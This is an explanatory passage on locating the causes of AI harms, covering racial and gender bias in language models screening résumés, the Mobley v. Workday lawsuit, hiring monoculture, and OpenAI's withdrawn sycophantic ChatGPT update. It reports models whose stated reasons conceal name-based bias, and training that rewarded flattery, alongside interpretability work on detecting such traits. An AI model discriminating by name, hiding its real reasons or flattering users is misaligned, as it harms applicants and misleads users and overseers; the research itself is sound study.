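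Real checks are unlikely to fail independently of the model. A tired clerk may catch the absurd errors and miss the plausible ones. With the same rates of 10% and 20%, the harm could occur in 0% of cases, if the clerk catches every error, or up to 10%, if she misses them all. To find the actual rate, an investigator needs to know which errors the model makes and which of those the clerk tends to miss, and studying only the model or only the clerk won't reveal both.

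Blame is a separate matter from explanation. Stinson distinguishes where in a system a bias is located from who is responsible for it, and notes that a biased dataset doesn't show that the people who gathered it were careless. Kasirzadeh and Klein likewise warn that their levels are not levels of blame, and think that an ethical problem can arise without anyone being at fault. Blame also doesn't have to add up to 100%. If a vendor knew about the errors and hid them, and a manager knew that nobody was checking, each may be fully to blame.

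## Race and gender bias in language models that screen job applicants

An employer can give a language model a résumé and a job description and ask whether to interview the candidate. To find out whether the answer depends on race or gender, researchers submit the same résumé twice under different names. Economists have tested human employers this way for more than twenty years. After the test, researchers can also change one thing inside a language model, which economists could never do with a hiring manager.

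In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a part of the model's activations that varied with race and gender. Neutralising it removed most of the bias. This is some of the strongest experimental evidence that a model's internals can explain a harm.

### The same résumé under two names

Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real résumés from people in information technology and dropped nine that were very long. They gave each résumé a name and pronouns that signalled race and gender, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) or Todd Baker (he/him), and changed nothing else in it. The model then gave a yes or no answer on whether to interview the applicant, in some tests after a sentence or two of reasoning. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates.

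The researchers tested commercial models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substituted in some tests) and four models with public weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in two sizes). Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second prohibited letting demographic characteristics influence the decision, whether by harming historically disadvantaged groups or by favouring them. The third asked the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The fourth was a long statement about equal opportunity, which included a warning that a language model might favour one group with good intentions.

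These instructions worked in a simple setting, where the gaps averaged over the four were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap between Black and White candidates in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

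Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The gaps reached 12 points across the main tests, and 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages on Meta's careers page about people from varied backgrounds were causing the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those passages. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir.

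The company text may have worked partly by making the models more selective. In the simple setting, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few decisions can have been close enough for a name to change them. In the realistic setting, Mistral Small accepted only 40%. Karvonen and Marks didn't separate this effect from the others, and they describe the interactions between parts of the prompt as unpredictable.

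Nobody in the experiment was applying for a real job, so the bad outputs harmed no one. If an employer used one of these models with such a prompt, the people harmed would include White men who missed an interview because of their names.

### Reasons that don't mention race

A recruiter reading the models' explanations would not have noticed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using the longer reasoning it was trained to produce, changed its decision when the name changed. They found no acknowledgment of the candidate's demographics in any of that reasoning.

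In one pair, the résumé described about twenty years of IT work for the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it rejected the candidate, citing the government background and the dated format, though it had identified both problems in Williams's résumé too. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

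In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a follow-up on the same résumé dataset, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unmentioned reasons. Their system uses a language model to generate factors that might affect a decision, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and for each factor it produces two versions of each résumé that differ in that factor. It reports an unmentioned bias if the decisions differ significantly between versions and the factor appears in the tested model's stated reasons in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Of seven models, five showed such a bias in favour of women and five in favour of Black candidates.

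These gaps were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 that Karvonen and Marks reported. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is consistent with the earlier finding that reasoning before answering reduces bias, and their strict statistical tests also miss borderline cases. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned race-related factors much more often than the others, in 67.5% of its ordinary responses compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. How much an employer can learn from the written reasoning therefore depends on the model.

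### Moving the activations to a midpoint

Since the explanations didn't help, Karvonen and Marks examined the model's activations. At every layer, they looked for one direction for race and one for gender, using a separate set of short, artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. Success on the real résumés would then show that the directions worked beyond the scenarios used to find them.

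For race, call the scenarios about White people X₊ and those about Black people X₋. At a given layer, the researchers averaged the activations h(x) for each group, over all positions in the text:

r₊ = the mean of h(x) for x in X₊

r₋ = the mean of h(x) for x in X₋

They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its usual spread:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activations, and ε is 0.0001, which prevents division by zero. Without this scaling, a few neurons with naturally large values could dominate the direction. Dividing d by its length gives u, a direction of length one.

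Writing ⟨v, u⟩ for the projection of an activation v onto u, the researchers took the point halfway between the two groups' averages as neutral:

b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

They did the same for gender. Then, while the model read a résumé and answered, they replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u_race⟩ − b_race) u_race − (⟨v, u_gender⟩ − b_gender) u_gender

Suppose the average activations for White and Black people lie at 3 and −1 along the race direction. The shift moves each activation to the midpoint, 1, so an activation at 2.6 moves down by 1.6 and one at −0.5 moves up by 1.5. If the race and gender directions overlap, each shift slightly disturbs the other, so the result is approximate. The researchers applied the shift at every layer and every position in the text, and left the model's weights unchanged.

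Setting the projection to zero is simpler and worked in early tests on Gemma-2 and Mistral Small, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero also isn't necessarily neutral. In the example, it is three times as far from the White average as from the Black average.

The midpoint method reduced the gaps in the realistic setting to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding membership of an alumni network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the method greatly reduced this bias too. The colleges may differ in prestige or in other ways, but a direction built to capture race would be unlikely to remove an effect of prestige. This result is the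 best evidence that the direction represents something about race in general rather than a set of first names.

The intervention had a cost, which varied between models. MMLU, in the table, is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Interview rate in the realistic setting before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
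| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, which seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups of equal size have interview rates 12 points apart and both end up between their old rates, the average can move by at most 6 points, but this model's average rose by 13.5. The shift appears to have made the model more lenient in general, which would matter to an employer with a fixed number of interviews to offer.

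### What the edit explains

The result fits the screening-off argument, since the careers page affected the models' decisions by changing their activations, where the researchers could intervene. Their repair worked for every company text in the tests, and someone who attributed the bias to the company's culture and saw no point in studying the model would have missed it.

Still, the edit controls the bias without fully explaining it. Moving the activations along the race direction changed the decisions while the résumé and the prompt stayed fixed, so the direction was a cause. But Karvonen and Marks don't trace how a careers page makes a model rely more on that direction. In an exploratory analysis, they checked whether race- and gender-related features inside a model could predict how biased it would become in realistic settings. They saw a suggestive correlation in a small number of models,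 but got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

It's also uncertain how much information about race and gender remains after such an edit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test on an older model, Llama-2-7B. Before any edit, a probe recovered a person's gender from the activations 78.1% of the time. Adding a direction for the other gender made the model prefer words for that gender in 92.6% of cases, but a newly trained probe then recovered the original gender 99.3% of the time. Karvonen and Marks instead move activations to a midpoint, so these figures don't carry over to their edit. The test still shows that an edit can change a model's output without removing the information. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to neutralise that information's influence on the decision.

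An edit may also reduce a measured bias for the wrong reason. For example, a model that accepted every applicant would show no gap between groups. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, where a model can often answer that the text doesn't give enough information. The paper records how often an edited model gives a definite answer instead, and it compares each bias direction with random directions of the same size. A comparison with random directions would also be useful in the résumé experiment.

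The researchers edited only the four models with public weights. An employer that rents a commercial model would normally have to ask the vendor to make the edit.

### Other models and other decisions

Race and gender bias in hiring decisions varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on the same 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, matched to real entry-level job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding ones, and for men 1.92 points more often than for women. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant racial gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant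 gap on race or gender.

So the choice of model can determine which group is disadvantaged, which is a reason to look for the cause inside the model. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training companies use to improve a model's behavior, after it has learned from text, first overcorrected the bias and later came closer to removing it. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it by retraining a model or examining its internals. Their prompt also left out company culture and any rule about the top 10%. Since Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in models that had passed a simple test, GPT-5.4-mini's good result may not hold with a real company's prompt.

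The direction of the bias also depends on what the model is asked to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. They asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral, to estimate each candidate's salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

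Part of this gap came from wording, because the female versions used adjectives like "empathetic" where the male ones used adjectives like "decisive". When Keita and colleagues made the wording identical for 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as the senior expert. A model might therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when suggesting pay. Karvonen and Marks measured only interview decisions, so their results don't show whether their gender edit would also close a pay gap.

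### Recruiters who follow the advice

The experiments so far measure only the model's answer. In a company, a recruiter may agree with the answer, overrule it or never read it. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Wilson and others had 528 people screen résumés with the help of simulated AI systems that preferred some races to others. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

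Here too, the model's effect depends on what people do with its output. Suppose a model recommends interviews for one group 10 percentage points more often than for another, and recruiters otherwise decide without bias. Interview rates then differ by 9 points if recruiters adopt 90% of the recommendations, and by 1 point if they adopt 10%. A recruiter's own bias could also cancel the model's bias or add to it.

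### Mobley v. Workday

A model's internals also can't show whether a gap counts as unlawful discrimination. The main American test is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform, and the employers rejected him every time. Golden (2024), a lawyer writing about the case, mentions that one rejection email reached Mobley at 1:55 a.m.

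In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that it only supplied software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to its tools. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

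Both rulings depend on facts about people and companies. Whether Workday is an agent depends on what its customers delegated to it, and two customers could delegate different amounts to the same model. Disparate impact depends on how groups fare, which a plaintiff can show with statistics on outcomes. A direction for race in the model's activations might help explain those statistics, but it wouldn't establish agency or disparate impact.

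American regulators also use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They may look more closely at a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Suppose a model's selection rates for two groups differ by 12 percentage points. Rates of 90% and 78% give a ratio of 0.87, which passes, but rates of 50% and 38% give a ratio of 0.76, which doesn't. An employer that raises its cut-off selects fewer applicants from both groups, so the ratio can fall below 80% even if the gap stays the same.

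Federal enforcement has also changed. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025, and that the president ordered agencies in April to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The statute didn't change, and Chang argues that the case for treating Workday as an agent rests on the statute and older common law rather than on the withdrawn guidance.

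In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people over forty join the case as a group. The standard at this first stage is low, and courts examine the evidence more closely later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In June 2026, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that claims under California law could proceed too. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by November 10, 2026, when Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

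Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says that two companies built the three features in dispute, that customers switch them on and configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined the case. According to Workday, the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

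The last argument rightly compares employers with and without the model, but it is weak evidence. Most job applications fail anywhere, so we would expect similar stories from both groups of employers even if the features made rejection somewhat more likely. A better test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants. Age bias is even harder to assess because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages, and their expert gave no opinion on causation.

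Mobley's résumé lists a degree from Morehouse, one of the colleges that led models to favour candidates in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. This coincidence shouldn't count for or against him, because he began applying in 2017, well before employers had such models, and nobody has shown that Workday's features work the same way.

### One model at many employers

Mobley's complaint is also about scale, since he applied through the same vendor's platform more than a hundred times. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which uses hiring as its main example, hypothesizes that shared components make outcomes more alike, so that the same people are rejected everywhere.

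Suppose a qualified candidate applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects her with probability 20%. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it gives them the same answer about her, they all reject her or none does. The probability of rejection by all ten is then one in five. If five employers share one model and five share another, independent model, it is 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 25.

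On average, a candidate gets two wrongful rejections out of ten in each of these cases. If the errors were independent, probably none of a million such candidates would be wrongly rejected all ten times, while a single shared model would wrongly reject about 200,000 of them every time and treat the other 800,000 correctly every time. An employer checking its own error rate would find 20% either way. An interpretability researcher might discover why the model makes the mistake, but studying the model wouldn't reveal how many employers have bought it.

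The example assumes that a shared model always gives the same answer. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that language models often won't, because each employer's description of itself changes the activations. Ten employers that rent one language model but write different prompts would fall between the two extremes.

The best evidence from real applications concerns an older kind of system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that had job applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. In this kind of high-volume hiring, employers typically rejected applicants the model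 didn't recommend.

Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for every position they applied to. On average, a model rejected 41.8% of applications, so if the ten decisions were independent, only about 0.02% of applicants would be rejected for all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but total rejection was also more common than chance would predict when the baseline used each position's own rate. In an earlier experiment with about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, which didn't share a single screening system, total rejection was about as common as chance predicts.

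Bommasani and colleagues counted rejections but didn't test whether the rejected people would have done the jobs well, so the 4% were not necessarily all rejected in error. They found that different companies shared 42 of the models, but few people applied to two companies using the same one. Most of the excess came from separate models that weighed the same game results in similar ways. It also seems that no applicant would have been rejected by every model. When the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on 939 applicants, each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models.

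In the same data, whether the models satisfy the four-fifths rule depends on how an investigator groups the applications. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the rule. When each position was checked separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should check each position because American guidelines measure discrimination job by job.

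Researchers disagree about whether monoculture is bad in itself. *Algorithmic Pluralism*, a 2023 paper on equal opportunity, treats it as a bottleneck that can shut people out of many opportunities at once, and cites an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that this is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers employers that each hire the best candidate still available. Even if they all use the same ranking, a person the first employer passes over may be the fifth's top choice, because the people ranked above her have taken other jobs. Monoculture then leaves as many people without work as a variety of algorithms would, though probably different people. This is a good objection to the claim that a shared model must shut more people out of work, but it applies less well to a fixed cut-off like the one pymetrics used,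 because a candidate below the cut-off stays below it however many of her rivals find jobs.

Part of the pattern at pymetrics came from a rule about retakes. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and every employer's model used the stored results in the meantime, so one bad session affected each application a person made for most of a year. Pymetrics could have allowed earlier retakes without changing any of its models.

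## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but only OpenAI could examine the model. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, could examine the activations of the models they tested, but their experiment involved no real job applicants.

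Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with users who are wrong. We can ask how the model produced flattering answers, why training gave it that tendency, and why OpenAI released it. Each question needs different evidence. A researcher would look for the mechanism by intervening on the model's activations, and for the cause in training by repeating the training with something changed. To find out why OpenAI released the model, she would read the company's records and interview the people who made that decision.

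Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. It is unusually detailed, but it is the company's account of its own mistake, and no outsider has checked it against internal records.

### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

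The rollback resembles an experiment in which the institution stays the same and the model changes. OpenAI restored the earlier weights in the same app, for the same users, and reported more balanced answers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that the update had included new weights as well as a new system prompt. The new weights therefore probably made a difference, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect because OpenAI had already changed the system prompt on Sunday.

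ChatGPT's scaffold also includes a memory, which can store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Two users who asked the same question could therefore get answers that differed in how flattering they were, even though the model's weights were the same.

### Why training favoured flattery

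OpenAI trains a new version of the model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and how much each signal counts toward the score affects how the finished model behaves.

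The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Let w be the weight on the thumbs signal, and let the total reward for a response be

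R = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores higher overall at w = 0.2 (0.72 to 0.66), but the flattering one does at w = 0.4 (0.72 to 0.64). The order flips when w passes about 0.29, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

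The update also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's staff had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but such changes can still produce a bad result when combined. In the example, if two changes each shift 0.2 of the weight to signals that favour flattery, the frank answer stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both.

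Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about this kind of training, suspects that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its predictions were too easy to exploit. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. ChatGPT users do both when they rate its responses. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

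This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery went away, then do the same for the other changes. OpenAI described no such test. Studying the finished model's weights wouldn't replace that test, because different training signals can produce the same tendency.

### Why OpenAI released it

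Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and of chat performance and personality. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked with each new model. Finally, a small number of real users tried it in an A/B test. Such a test compares two versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they prefer, and how much they use the product.

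The automated tests of the April update generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though some of them were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but none of this had become a test that a new version had to pass.

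OpenAI then went with the measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Lambert finds the decision easy to understand, because researchers and engineers are used to trusting what they can measure. He estimates that they had hundreds of favourable signals, while a few people felt uneasy.

Some of those signals were not fully independent of the model's training. Training had rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up, so the model was likely to do well on the test whether or not its answers were good for users.

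Small tests also miss rare harms. If the update led one user in 100,000 to make a dangerous decision, a test with 10,000 people would have about a one in ten chance of including such a user. Among 500 million users, there would be 5,000.

Lambert attributes the flattery to a simple error in training and evaluation, though he says a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. He says people who train model behaviour at the leading companies told him they weren't thinking at all about keeping users hooked. Examining the model's internals can't settle this dispute, because a company could arrive at the same weights by accident or by design, but emails and meeting minutes might.

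### Flattery inside other models

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the withdrawn model's internals. OpenAI's account doesn't include one, and outsiders don't have the weights. What researchers know about the mechanism of flattery comes from other models, mostly smaller ones with public weights.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether the behaviours called sycophancy have a single cause. They wrote simple questions in which the user proposes an answer. For example, the user says he believes 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model answers 5, it shows sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6 and the model agreed, that would be genuine agreement. A model that starts by calling the user brilliant shows sycophantic praise, whatever number it then gives. The researchers used only questions that the model answered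 correctly when the user offered no opinion, so that a wrong answer would reflect deference rather than ignorance.

For each behaviour they computed a direction by subtracting average activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open-weight model, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.07. The early layers therefore represent agreement in general, while later ones represent agreeing with a truth and agreeing with an error differently, even though the model repeats what the user said in both cases. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

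The main experiment tested whether the directions affect what the model does. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the models along each direction, one layer at a time, and counted how often each behaviour occurred. The table gives the change in the targeted behaviour in percentage points, averaged over layers. The figure in brackets is the average of the larger change in the other two behaviours, also in percentage points.

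| Direction changed | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

So steering can make a model agree with more errors without making it praise people more. The separation was less clear for praise in Llama, where the side effect was as large as some of the intended effects elsewhere in the table. The separation also held, with smaller effects, on harder questions about popular misconceptions. Before any steering, 49.8% of the larger Qwen model's answers to these questions had agreed with a user's misinformation.

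Agreement can have more than one mechanism. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran models on multiple-choice science questions with and without a user's wrong opinion, then patched activations from the plain runs into the runs with the opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to influence the final position in the text around layer 12, while the model settled on an answer only after layer 16. Switching off the few early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. But when the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, a different set of heads pushed the model away from its correct answer.

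Models also differ in how they represent sycophancy. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to a user's false claim with adopting a user's opinion after first staying neutral. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for the two were nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. A probe trained to recognise capitulation on facts scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma (0.5 is guessing) but only 0.61 in Llama. Steering Llama with two separate directions worked better than using a single combined one, reducing its rate of opinion sycophancy to 7% rather than 14%.

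The mechanisms found in Llama may therefore not explain why GPT-4o flattered people. The behaviour may also differ. These experiments mostly measure whether a model abandons a correct answer or a neutral position, whereas OpenAI described a model that fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that sycophancy probably includes emotional validation and other behaviours that they didn't study.

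Controlling sycophancy doesn't require knowing how the model produces it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits. As Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it, that work automated the same kind of subtraction to monitor and adjust sycophancy at scale. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that nobody had built with sycophancy in mind. The best of these critical roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, so a direction can evidently reduce sycophancy without being its cause.

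### Would a check of the internals have caught it?

A defender of interpretability could reply that OpenAI's tests failed because they examined only the model's outputs, and that examining its internals before launch would have revealed the problem. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own research on GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which appeared less than two months after the rollback, studies why a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

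The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They measured which features became more active after the bad training, picked 1,000 candidates, and tested each by steering the model with it. Of the ten features with the strongest effect, the most powerful responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to an ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed such answers.

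Wang and colleagues then varied how much of the training data was bad. Ordinary tests of the model's answers first detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. With only 5% bad data, the tests still measured 0% misalignment, but the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially. If a similar feature tracks flattery, OpenAI could have seen that feature rise by comparing the April version with its predecessor.

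Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits to this approach. They already knew which bad behaviour they were looking for, a grading model could recognise it easily, and their training was brief and narrow, so the relevant features were among the most obvious changes. The April update combined many adjustments meant to alter the model's personality. Hundreds of features might have changed, most of them as intended, and somebody would have had to notice that one of them was a problem. The researchers did find the toxic and sarcastic personas among the top 100 changed features even when they ignored their test for misalignment, so reading through such a list may be feasible. But they don't know whether someone could identify the features that cause a bad behaviour without already having a test for it.

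OpenAI might have detected the increase in sycophancy from the model's answers alone, by asking it questions with wrong opinions attached. Public benchmarks for sycophancy had existed since at least 2024. But OpenAI's launch tests didn't cover it, and a company that doesn't think to test answers for flattery is unlikely to look for it in the activations. An open-ended comparison of features is more promising than a monitor for a known direction, because it could show a change that nobody had thought to test for.

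Only OpenAI had the weights, so only OpenAI, or an outside auditor it had given access, could have run either check. The result would have gone to the same people who weighed the testers' doubts against the A/B test. A chart showing that a flattery feature had doubled might have impressed them more than the testers' feeling that something was off. They might also have discounted it as one bad number among hundreds of good ones, particularly if nobody had decided beforehand how large an increase was too large.

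After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process. If OpenAI had applied the rule on blocking launches in April, it might never have released the update, though the model's weights would have been the same. The release therefore depended on a rule for weighing evidence, which no one could have learned by examining the model.

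Research on internals can, however, reveal something about training history. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models, and searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that caused misalignment. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A similar search might show where a model picked up its flattering manner, but not that a thumbs-up button later strengthened it or why the company decided to use the button.

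### Personal advice

OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the episode was that people had started to use ChatGPT "for deeply personal advice", which it had seen much less of a year earlier. The company had not made this use a primary focus, but said it would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

How people use the model affects how much its flattery matters. Telling a programmer that her question is excellent wastes a second or two of her time, but telling someone who asks whether to cut off his family that his anger is justified may do much more harm. Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn version was a better assistant for most tasks and failed only in personal reflection and debate. The share of users who come for personal advice is a fact about the public, and it was changing while the tests stayed the same.

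OpenAI's two statements don't identify anyone who was harmed during those few days. They describe bad outputs and say that sycophantic conversations can cause distress and raise concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour. The claims about serious harm to particular people come from lawsuits that cover a much longer period of ChatGPT's use.

### The lawsuits over suicide

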